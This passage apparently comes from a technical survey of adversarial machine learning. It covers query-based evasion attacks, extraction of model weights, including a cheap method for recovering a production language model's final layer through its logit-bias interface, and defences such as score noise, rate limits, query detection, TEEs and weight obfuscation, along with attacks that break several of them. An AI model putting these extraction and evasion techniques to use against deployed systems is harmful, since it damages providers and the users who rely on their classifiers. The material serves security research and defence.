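| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,000 | 20.5% | 164 |
| RayS | Labels | 1,000 | 89.5% | 312 |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels | 1,000 | 97.5% | 131 |

Label-only attacks no longer need thousands of queries, as the last row shows. Older ones did, and Dashtbani and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on score-based attacks, which they say need only dozens. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. With the same pixel limit, they succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average.

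These networks had no adversarial training, and the limit of 0.05 is larger than the usual 8/255. Against adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues reached success rates of at most 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on ImageNet within 1,000 queries.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also use queries to rebuild the model and then attack the copy. Linear models are the easiest to rebuild. If the service returns the score w · x + b, recovering d weights and b takes d + 1 queries, so six were enough for the toy spam filter with its five weights. If the service returns a probability p instead, the attacker can convert it to the score with ln(p/(1 − p)). Rebuilding a linear Android malware detector with 10,000 yes-or-no features would take 10,001 queries, if the attacker knows the features and can set each one separately.

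If the service returns only labels, the attacker can use binary search to find points on the decision boundary, where w · x + b = 0. In general, d of these points determine w and b up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the boundary. This takes perhaps ten or twenty times as many queries, and it requires features that can vary continuously.

Attackers usually copy a deep network by sending it a large set of inputs, recording the answers, and training a new network to give the same ones. The inputs must resemble those the service normally receives, but the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. The copy's weights will be quite different from the original's, but that hardly matters for evasion, since Šrndić and Laskov's crude substitute for PDFrate was good enough to guide their attack.

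Exact recovery of a network's weights is possible in some cases because of how common networks compute. A typical hidden neuron outputs max(0, w · x + b), so it contributes nothing until w · x + b rises above zero. The network's output therefore has a constant slope until some neuron switches on or off, and there it has a kink. Take a network with one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The gradient is (0, 0) on one side of the kink and (6, −3) on the other. The difference is a multiple of the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The attacker can't tell which multiple, but doesn't need to, because the next layer's weights can be rescaled to compensate. Repeating this for every neuron, layer by layer, recovers the whole network.

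This method of recovering parameters through queries needs very precise scores, inputs that the attacker can vary in tiny steps, and a fairly simple architecture. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used it to recover a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in about three million queries. Commercial models are far larger, and many image services accept only 256 levels per pixel, which limits how finely an attacker can vary the input.

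However, attackers have recovered part of a commercial model. The last step of a language model multiplies a hidden vector g, of length h, by a matrix W with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, which produces a list of raw scores, or logits. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of W's h columns. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, an attacker who collects lists from different prompts will find that, after h of them, each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. This reveals h, and the lists also determine W up to multiplication by an h × h matrix.

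Commercial services do not return all the logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how to recover them when a service reports the log probabilities of the K most likely tokens and lets users raise the logits of tokens they choose. OpenAI's interface let users change the logits of up to 300 tokens by up to 100 each. If K is 5, the attacker gives the same large boost to a reference token and four others so that the service reports all five. The differences between their log probabilities equal the differences between their original logits, because the boost cancels out. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes about 25,000 queries.

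The attack recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces to make such attacks harder. The final layer alone is not enough for a white-box evasion attack, which needs the gradient back to the input. An attacker who wants to evade a large model would do better to train a functional copy or find a suitable public model.

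### Rounding and withholding scores

The easiest defence to implement is to report scores less precisely. If a small change to an image lowers the gap from 0.634 to 0.631, a service that reports two decimal places returns 0.63 both times, and an attacker using finite differences gets no information from the comparison. The attacker can respond by making larger changes, as Square Attack already does.

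Rounding hinders model extraction more, though the attacker can choose queries that rounding affects least. A reported probability of 0.98 could come from any score between 3.66 and 4.18, whereas 0.50 means the score is within 0.02 of zero. An attacker extracting a linear model would therefore choose inputs close to the decision boundary.

Withholding all scores blocks Square Attack and finite differences on scores. It does not block the language model attack if users can still adjust the logits, because *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also describes versions that need only the top token. These versions search for the boost that makes another token the top one, which takes more queries. Withholding scores also deprives honest users of a warning when the model is unsure. Label-only attacks now succeed within a few hundred queries, so withholding scores may not even double the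 attacker's work.

### Noise on the output

A defender who wants to keep reporting scores can make them unreliable, for example by adding random noise to the logits. In Dashtbani and colleagues' ImageNet test, the noise lowered the model's accuracy by 2.2 points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 88% of images within 10,000 queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the logits by the same random number m, drawn again for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Suppose there are two classes whose logits differ by 1. If m is 2, the reported probability of the leading class is 88%. The attacker makes a helpful change that reduces the difference to 0.8, but this time m is 4, and the reported probability rises to 96%. The attacker concludes that the change was harmful and undoes it.

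Square Attack's success on ImageNet fell from 100% to 60% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 49% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. Averaging ten answers per step, a form of EOT, helped the attacker only moderately. On CIFAR-10, it raised success from 40% to 55% for the narrower range and from 36% to 43% for the wider one.

But averaging is not the best response to this defence. When there are at least three classes, the attacker can compute

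(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃) = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(p₁/p₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the reported probabilities. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the ratio is 0.5 whatever m is, and it reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie. An attacker can use it in place of L and ignore the randomness. Very large values of m would prevent this by pushing the reported probabilities to 0 and 1, but such a service is in effect returning only labels.

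### Noise on hidden features

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) instead add Gaussian noise with variance ν to the features h in one or more hidden layers, drawing fresh noise for each query. The method works on an already trained network.

Their analysis asks how often the noise leads a random-search attacker to the wrong decision. The attacker tries a random change with variance μ, which alters L by an amount with standard deviation √μ ‖∇ₓL‖. The attacker compares two answers, each with its own noise, so the comparison has an error with standard deviation √(2ν) ‖∇ₕL‖. If the network is roughly linear over such small distances, the probability of keeping a bad change or rejecting a good one is

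(1/π) arctan(r), where r = √(2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖

The attacker is wrong 25% of the time when the noise and the real effect are equally large (r = 1), and 40% of the time when r is 3. This error rate can never exceed 50%, so beyond some point more noise lowers the classifier's accuracy while adding little protection.

An attacker can lower the error rate by reducing r in the formula. Averaging ten answers divides r by √10, which reduces a 40% error rate to 24% but requires ten times as many queries per step. Making larger changes reduces r without extra queries.

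The defender wants to add noise at a layer where it disrupts the attacker's comparisons but seldom changes the label of an unaltered image. In VGG19, an older image network, adding noise at the deeper layers balanced these goals better than adding it to the input. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 queries of Square Attack, with noise levels that lower each network's clean accuracy by roughly two to three points.

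| Network | No defence | Noise on the input | Noise on hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

On ImageNet, most of the benefit comes from adding noise at all, and its location matters less. Location mattered much more for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 58% with noise in the hidden layers and 27% with noise in the input. When the attacker averaged ten answers per step within the same limit of 10,000 queries, accuracy fell to 23% and 3%.

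Unlike random scaling, this noise can change the label of an image near the decision boundary, so it also disrupts label-only attacks. Under one such attack, SignFlip, hidden noise raised VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6% to 77%, though input noise raised it to 86%. Under 1,000 queries of Square Attack, a small CIFAR-10 network kept 78% accuracy with both hidden noise and adversarial training, compared with 38% with noise alone and 33% with adversarial training alone.

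### Scores designed to mislead

Random errors average out, so some defenders introduce systematic ones. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022) adjusts the reported scores so that L appears to rise and fall like a sine wave as the real gap shrinks. An attacker who only accepts changes that lower L gets stuck in the first trough.

Dashtbani and colleagues countered AAA with the Pendulum attack. After k failed attempts to lower L, the attacker tries to raise it instead, and after k more failures switches back. This carries the attack out of one trough, over the next peak and down the other side. On CIFAR-10, it increased Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%, but the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

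Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the false scores more carefully. For each query, the server does the following:

1. It runs the model and computes the true gradient of L.
2. It searches for different class probabilities whose gap, as the attacker would measure it, slopes as far away from the true gradient as possible. The new probabilities may differ from the real ones by a total of about 0.5.
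3. It restores the original winning class if the search has changed it, and returns the new probabilities.

The method uses no randomness, so averaging repeated queries does not help the attacker. If the apparent and true gradients are at an angle θ, a random-search attacker taking very small steps makes the wrong decision with probability θ/π. An angle of 90° would make the scores useless to the attacker, and a larger angle would mislead the attacker more often than not.

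The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1,000 queries. SignHunter is another score-based attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square Attack success | SignHunter success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise on the input | 1.0 points | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise on the output | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling | 0 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 32.1% |
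| Gradient confusion | 0 | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion did best here, but AAA was better against both attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. Gradient confusion also adds about 15% to the computing time and distorts the scores more than the other methods. On ImageNet, it changed the scores by an average total of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling.

The misdirection may not explain all of this success. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient was on average only 25° to 28° away from the true one. An attacker who followed a gradient 28° off would keep 88% of the white-box effect. Because the server solves a separate optimisation problem for every query, the scores may also change abruptly between neighbouring images. If so, an attacker could average the scores over slightly different images, much as attackers did with k-winners-take-all networks.

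Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer, but neither suited the defence. The first averaged repeated answers, which only wastes queries because the defence is deterministic and its answers are identical. It succeeded on 24% of images. The second, the Pendulum attack, exploits a wave that gradient confusion does not produce, and it succeeded on 30%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 34%.

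Random scaling and gradient confusion both leave the winning label unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, which works as well as it would without the defence. These methods therefore protect a model at most as well as withholding the scores would.

### Rate limits and detection of related queries

A service can also limit how often each user can query the classifier. Researchers commonly allow an attack 10,000 queries per image, which would take about a week at one query a minute. The table applies the same rate limit to other attacks.

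| Attack | Queries | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack on a commercial service | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Square Attack on an ImageNet network | 74 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| Label-only attack on an ImageNet network | 131 | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Pendulum attack on AAA | 2,946 | 2 days |
| One full list of a language model's logits | 25,000 | 17 days |
| Exact recovery of a 100,000-parameter network | 3 million | 5.7 years |

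The evasion figures are averages for one image. A limit of one query a minute hardly slows the best of these attacks, but it makes exact extraction impractical for a single user. It also strengthens defences that multiply the number of queries an attack needs, since they can turn an attack that takes an hour into one that takes days. But an attacker with 100 accounts can divide all these times by 100, and an honest customer with a thousand photographs to label would have to wait most of a day.

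Another weakness of query attacks is that they send long series of nearly identical images. The detector Blacklight computes a short fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many recent ones match. Liu and colleagues tested it against six older attacks with a limit of 100 queries. It detected five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time, on average within the first dozen queries. However, it never detected their own attack after they adapted it to Blacklight, and this adapted version succeeded on 43% of images. Detection therefore works well against an attacker who uses published tools unchanged, but much less well against one who knows which detector is running.

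### Attacks prepared offline

All these measures make the service's answers scarcer, vaguer or misleading, so they do not hinder an attacker who prepares a transfer attack on a surrogate model and sends the service only the finished image. Any rate limit would allow that single request, a detector has no earlier queries to compare it with, and false scores come too late to mislead the attacker. Noise might restore the correct label if the image has only just crossed the decision boundary, but the attacker can push the image further past it.

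A surrogate also lets an attacker succeed more often with the same number of queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, ran a label-only attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Without surrogates, the attack succeeded on 16% of images within 2,000 queries and 31% within 10,000. When it used two public image networks as surrogates to suggest search directions, it succeeded on 49% and 79% within the same limits.

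A functional copy also lets the attacker craft any number of adversarial examples without contacting the service. The attacker only needs to query the service while building the copy, and can spread those queries over months and many accounts. A limit on queries per image or per day slows the building, but has no effect once the attacker has the copy.

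## Hiding parameters on a device the attacker holds

Many classifiers run on the user's phone, car or camera, where they respond faster, work offline and keep the user's data on the device. The provider then can't hide the parameters on a server. An attacker can buy the device, unpack its software, read its memory and query the classifier as often as they like. An adversarial example that works on this copy also works on every other device running the same model.

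### Why a shipped model counts as readable

An app is an archive that anyone can unpack with free tools. The model inside is usually a file in a standard format, such as Google's .tflite or Apple's .mlmodel, which contains the layer structure and the trained weights. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can fully extract the model from either the app or the phone's memory.

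Encrypting the model file hides the weights from people who only unpack the app. But the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, so an attacker who controls the operating system can copy the decrypted weights from memory.

Apple's NeuralHash shows how quickly a shipped model can become a white-box target. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network on the phone would turn each photo into a 96-bit code, or hash, that stayed the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. Within two weeks a developer had found the network already in the operating system and published instructions for converting it to a standard format. Others soon produced unrelated images with the same hash. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt later used gradients to alter a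 photo slightly so that its hash no longer matched.

NeuralHash sets each bit according to whether a number is positive or negative. Like rounding, this step hides the gradient, but an attacker who has the network can use the gradients of the numbers instead. Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version, and that a second, secret hash on its servers would check any matches. The second hash could catch false matches but would not help against evasion, because a photo that no longer matched on the phone would never be checked on the server. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

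### From a compiled app to a gradient attack

Having a phone model's weights is not quite enough for a gradient attack, because mobile software does not compute gradients. Researchers had therefore usually attacked phone models through surrogate models. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) built REOM, a tool that converts a mobile model into one that supports gradients.

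They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models. Existing converters handled only 16 of them, mostly because of changes that make a model run efficiently on a phone. For example, many mobile models store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255 and recover its real value with

w = (stored number − zero point) × scale

A stored 140 stands for a weight of (140 − 128) × 0.02 = 0.24 when the zero point is 128 and the scale is 0.02. REOM does this calculation in advance and puts ordinary weights in the new model. It also breaks mobile-only operations into basic arithmetic, and replaces unfamiliar operations with standard ones that give nearly the same outputs on 100 random inputs. It converted 226 of the 244 models, and the 18 failures all involved custom or outdated operations.

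Zhou, Gao and colleagues then attacked nine image classifiers. They ran 400 steps of PGD on the converted copy of each classifier and tested the resulting images on the original mobile model. For comparison, they found a similar public model for each target, trained it further on suitable images, and used it as a surrogate. The table shows how often the attacks caused a misclassification.

| Budget (straight-line distance) | Converted copy, average of nine | Surrogate, average of nine | Converted copy, ImageNet model | Surrogate, ImageNet model |
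|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35.9% | 1.2% | 89.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 4.8% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 10.2% |

The study's headline comparison, 89.03% against 10.23%, comes only from the ImageNet model, and the surrogate attack had a budget 100 times larger. At the smallest budget, four of the nine models withstood at least 97% of attacks even though the attacker had their weights. At the largest budget, attacks using the converted copies succeeded almost every time, while those using surrogates succeeded on 2% to 41% of images, depending on the model.

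Keeping the weights secret would therefore help considerably against this surrogate attack. However, the attack used a single surrogate and no technique designed to improve transfer, and the comparison did not include an attacker who queries the phone.

### Disguising the model in software

Developers can make a model file harder to interpret. ModelObfuscator renames the operations, moves the weights out of the model file into compiled code, and adds false layers and connections that don't change the model's output. One false layer might multiply every value by 4 and a later one divide by 4. CustomDLCoder eliminates the model file by translating the whole network into program code, which the developer compiles into the app.

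These measures break tools that expect a standard file, but the phone must still run the real computation with the real weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, report that ModelObfuscator does not withstand analysis of the app's code, and that neither defense stops an attack prepared on one device from working on another. The second result is expected because both defenses preserve the model's outputs.

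Zhou, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing the names of standard operations with random strings, or splitting the model into several files that only the app's code can assemble. Both slow the app down. Renaming may also give little protection against their own tool, REOM, which uses names only to decide which standard operation to try first and confirms a match by comparing outputs. The custom operations that REOM failed on had no standard equivalent with similar outputs.

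Attackers also need to defeat software obfuscation only once. Anyone who recovers the model can publish it, and later attackers then need no skill in reverse engineering.

### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents even someone who controls the operating system from reading decrypted weights. If the whole model runs inside the TEE, the device's owner sees only the classifier's outputs. Most studies of such defences assume that the TEE is secure and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or memory access.

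The main obstacle is the TEE's limited memory and speed. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives a limit of 30 MB for some uses of TrustZone, the TEE on many phones, while large transformers often exceed 500 MB. Some graphics processors (GPUs) have their own TEEs, but these are mostly for servers. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that running everything in a laptop's TEE took eight to nine times as long as their own method, which took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running an unprotected model on the GPU. Running everything in the TEE therefore took very roughly 20 to 45 times as long as running the model unprotected.

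Queyrut and colleagues put only the first layers in the TEE, specifically to prevent evasion. Their method, Pelta, is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant could use its copy to craft adversarial examples against the others. If u is the output of the hidden layers, the gradient that this attacker needs is

∇ₓJ = (∂u/∂x)ᵀ ∇ᵤJ

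The attacker can compute the second factor from the readable layers, but Pelta hides the first, so the attacker cannot continue the calculation back to the input. Queyrut and colleagues report that this mitigated six white-box attacks, including PGD, but offers no defence against black-box attacks.

Pelta leaves the later layers readable, so an informed attacker could estimate the missing factor with Rusu and colleagues' bypass attack. If the attacker can also see the values that leave the TEE, they can train the bypass layer to reproduce them directly.

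### A layer split between two processors

Most recent designs keep the weights outside the TEE in disguise. The GPU does the large matrix multiplications with the disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the results. Take a layer that computes Wx, where each row of W holds the weights of one neuron. The TEE chooses a secret scale for each row, which it writes as a diagonal matrix D, and a secret reordering Π. It gives the GPU

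W̃ = ΠDW

The GPU computes W̃x, and the TEE recovers the true output with

Wx = D⁻¹Π⁻¹(W̃x)

Suppose the private weights are

- row 1: (5, 1)
- row 2: (1, 4)
- row 3: (−2, 3)

The TEE multiplies the rows by 2, 0.5 and 10, and moves the third row to the top. The GPU receives (−20, 30), (10, 2) and (0.5, 2). For the input (1, 2), it returns 40, 14 and 4.5. The TEE divides these by 10, 2 and 0.5 to get 4, 7 and 9, then puts them back in order as 7, 9 and 4, which are the outputs of the original rows.

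For a layer with 768 rows of 768 weights, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications and the TEE only 768 divisions. Designers like the method because it leaves the TEE so little work, and they avoid stronger disguises that would leave it more. For example, adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide W well, but the TEE would have to compute Rx, which takes as much work as the original layer.

### Matching rows to a public model

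Companies often start from a public pre-trained model and train it further on their own data, which changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the public model's rows in the example were (4, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, 2). An attacker can compare the directions of two rows by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

| Row on the GPU | Public row 1 | Public row 2 | Public row 3 |
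|---|---|---|---|
| (−20, 30) | −0.34 | 0.61 | **0.98** |
| (10, 2) | **1.00** | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.47 | **1.00** | 0.51 |

The largest value in each line shows the row's original position, because rescaling a row by a positive number or reordering the rows doesn't change any row's direction. The attacker then rescales each row to match the length of its public counterpart. This turns (10, 2) into about (4.0, 0.8), which has exactly the right direction but is 19% too short. Training on a small set of labelled examples can correct the lengths. Matching is easier in real layers than in this example, because the cosine between two unrelated rows of 768 weights is typically only about 0.04 in magnitude.

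*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 study, used this comparison in an attack called ArrowMatch and showed that five widely used schemes were vulnerable. It also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each row by adding a multiple of one secret direction v:

exposed row i = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The TEE can undo this cheaply by computing v · x once and subtracting the right multiple of it from each output.

The scheme is vulnerable because every row uses the same v. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimate v from all the exposed rows together, remove the component along it, and match what remains to the public model. If v pointed along the last of 768 coordinates, for instance, the attacker could ignore that coordinate and compare the other 767. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the hidden positions without any queries.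 The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation in a form similar to Learning with Errors.

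Using more secret directions protects the model better, but each one adds work for the TEE. With 64 directions, a language classifier rebuilt by the attack agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing between the task's two classes, although the attack still matched nearly every position.

### Reused and refreshed secrets

Some designs also add noise to the data that the GPU processes. The TEE must account for the noise's effect on each result, and computing that effect for new noise every time would be slow, so designers may prepare a fixed set of noise vectors and combine them in different ways. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on this shortcut. Because all the noise comes from the same small set, an attacker can derive a filter that cancels it, recover the secret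 reorderings layer by layer, and read out all the weights.

Changing the disguise regularly can also backfire, because each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight disguises in seven published schemes use only four operations: reordering, rescaling, altering a few scattered weights, and adding masks from a few shared directions. The paper's attack, Collapse, can undo all four at once. To line up two versions of a layer, it takes a group of rows from each and counts how many independent directions the groups span together, which is lowest when both contain the same rows. With four versions lined up, it can separate the changing masks from the constant weights.

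In tests on language and image classifiers, Collapse produced copies that averaged 90% to 91% accuracy against five of the schemes and a combination of all four operations. An attacker who had the unprotected weights reached 91.1%. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on 1% of the task's data reached 62.5% accuracy.

Zhou, Li and colleagues then propose a stronger disguise that mixes pairs of rows and also the weights within them. It reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%. But they tested it only against the original Collapse, which assumes no such mixing, and do not claim it would withstand an attack designed for it. With this disguise, one block of a language model took 903 milliseconds to run, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took less than 5 milliseconds of this, and the prototype used the rest of the time to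 disguise, transfer and correct data.

### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet uses a much denser disguise and doesn't return to the TEE after every layer. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the TEE chooses random matrices P, Q₀ and Q₁ and releases PXQ₀ and Q₀⁻¹WQ₁. The GPU multiplies them:

(PXQ₀)(Q₀⁻¹WQ₁) = P(XW)Q₁

The result is the correct output, disguised for the next layer. An activation such as max(0, x) acts on each number separately, so applying it after this mixing would give the wrong result. Amulet therefore switches temporarily to a disguise that only shuffles the numbers and multiplies them by positive factors, which max(0, x) preserves. The TEE disguises the input, recovers the final output and reveals only the winning label.

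The slowdown of 2.8 to 4.8 times was the same for small and large models, and accuracy did not change. The largest image network grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the exposed data contain no information about the weights. It treats layers one at a time and assumes that the random matrices on either side of W are independent. Amulet's own formulas for the attention blocks in transformers do not fit this assumption, because the same matrix N disguises both the input and the output of a block. An attacker can multiply two of the exposed weight matrices and get

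(N⁻¹WᵥS)(S⁻¹WₒN) = N⁻¹(WᵥWₒ)N

This product has the same eigenvalues (a set of numbers that characterise a matrix) as the private WᵥWₒ, so the exposed weights reveal some information about the private ones. It is unclear whether an attacker could use this information to recover a usable model, but comparing these products with those of a public model would be a natural first step.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image networks by subtracting a secret mixture of random filters from each real filter, hiding decoys among the results, and shuffling the order. Attackers who tried to copy the model using the disguised weights reached only 0.56 times the accuracy of a black-box attacker, who used only the model's outputs. The disguised weights misled the attack, but an attacker can ignore them, so a better attack would do at least as well as a black-box one. The result therefore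 doesn't mean that the defence is better than complete secrecy.

The efficient version of MirageNet has a weakness similar to ArrowCloak's, because it subtracts the same mixture C from every filter in a layer. The difference between two exposed filters is then

(W₁ − C) − (W₂ − C) = W₁ − W₂

The two private filters differ only in this and in the shuffling. The tests in the paper do not appear to exploit this. MirageNet processed images at about 71% of the speed of a plain TEE and GPU system. The paper is evidently a draft, because its abstract still contains a reminder to replace a figure.

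### Why tests of copying say little about evasion

Amulet, MirageNet, ArrowCloak and the disguises that Zhou, Li and colleagues studied all aim to stop people copying a model, and none of these studies tests evasion. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found the same gap. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences dealt with intellectual property theft.

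A scheme that protects against copying can still leave evasion easy. Such schemes usually aim to leave a thief with no better copy than one built from the target's answers and a public model, such as the 62.5% copies in the tests of Collapse. A company can reasonably consider such a copy worthless, but a poor copy can still guide evasion, as Šrndić and Laskov's substitute for PDFrate did. The public model the company started from may also be a good surrogate, because it shares most of the target's learned features.

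An attacker who holds the device can also query it. Mao and colleagues state explicitly that Amulet isn't meant to stop black-box attacks, and the best label-only attacks could finish within minutes even at one query a second. A TEE could limit how many queries it answers, but a car's camera may have to classify many frames every second.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues did test evasion. They accept that an attacker will read the model on one device, and try to stop the resulting adversarial examples from working on others. Their method, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the model by adding neurons whose effects cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and slightly changing the weights. The first two measures leave the outputs unchanged, so the resistance to transferred examples must come mainly from the changed weights. At the recommended settings, the weight changes altered performance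 on ordinary inputs by 3.3% on average.

| Attacker crafts examples on | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One user's version | Other users' versions | 45.5% |
| One user's version | Original model | 41.6% |
| Original model | Users' versions | 80.0% |

The provider therefore has to keep the original model secret. If the provider made it by slightly changing a public model, an attacker may already have a close approximation.

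VeilNN did somewhat better than retraining a separate model for each device. As the attacks grew stronger, the share it blocked fell from 57% to 35%, compared with a fall from 44% to 30% for retraining. Adversarial training blocked 0%, probably because of how Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted. An example that fools one device always fools an identical one, so adversarial training would score zero if they counted only examples that had already fooled the first device. That measure ignores the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that fewer examples fool the first device.

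Each of these attacks started from a single version of the model. An attacker with several phones could look for an image that fools the model versions on all of them, much as EOT averages over a defence's random choices. Such an image would be more likely to work on a phone the attacker has never seen.

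## What theory says about hiding a classifier

Many attempts to obfuscate classifiers on devices failed because of a particular flaw, such as a secret direction that every row of a layer shared. A better design might avoid such flaws. Cryptographers have studied how much even perfect obfuscation could hide, and their results apply to classifiers as well as other programs.

### Running a perfectly disguised classifier

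A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can make sense of the code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call the ideal a "virtual black box". Anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the disguised program, they could also compute by running the original on inputs of their choice. Formally, let O(C) be the disguised version of a program C. For every efficient attacker A who tries to answer a yes-or-no question about C, there must be an efficient simulator S, which sees only C's outputs, such that

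| Pr( A(O(C)) = yes ) − Pr( S = yes ) | is negligible

Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the inputs get longer.

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop evasion. The obfuscated classifier must give the same answers as the original, and an attacker who has a copy can run it as often as they like, so every query attack still works. No provider can limit the queries or watch for suspicious ones. An attacker can work out the toy spam filter's weights from its scores, so perfect obfuscation would hide nothing about it.

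Obfuscation can hide more about a deep network, but an attacker may not need the hidden information. If the obfuscated program outputs class scores, estimating the gradient for seven steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 image takes 7 × 3,073 = 21,511 runs, or about 22 seconds at a thousand runs a second. If it outputs only labels, the attacker can use a label-only attack. Perfect obfuscation would therefore turn a white-box attacker into a black-box attacker with unlimited queries.

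### No obfuscator works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that the ideal is also unattainable in general. The idea behind the proof uses two programs that contain the same secret numbers, α and β:

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however well disguised, can run D on C and get 1. Someone who can only query them has no code to give D and almost no chance of guessing α, so C looks like a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals something that queries do not. The full result combines the two programs into one whose original source code an attacker can quickly reconstruct from any efficient program that computes the same function.

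The result also covers obfuscators that only approximately preserve the program's answers. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, it extends to shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple neuron, so limiting obfuscation to small neural networks would not avoid the problem.

Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is somewhat contrived, and some useful programs can be obfuscated. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes a method for password checks, in which the program stores only a scrambled value of the password and compares it with each scrambled input. This works because nearly every query to a password check returns "no" and reveals almost nothing, whereas a classifier's answers reveal much more to an attacker.

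Weaker kinds of obfuscation avoid the impossibility result. An indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees only that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to a "best-possible" guarantee that the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-founded assumptions, but it is far too slow to use.

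Listing a network's neurons in a different order doesn't change its outputs. An indistinguishability obfuscator would hide the original order, but every version has the same adversarial examples. The guarantee also doesn't specify what stays hidden. If every program of similar size that computes the function reveals useful gradients, the obfuscated one may reveal them too.

### The record of white-box cryptography

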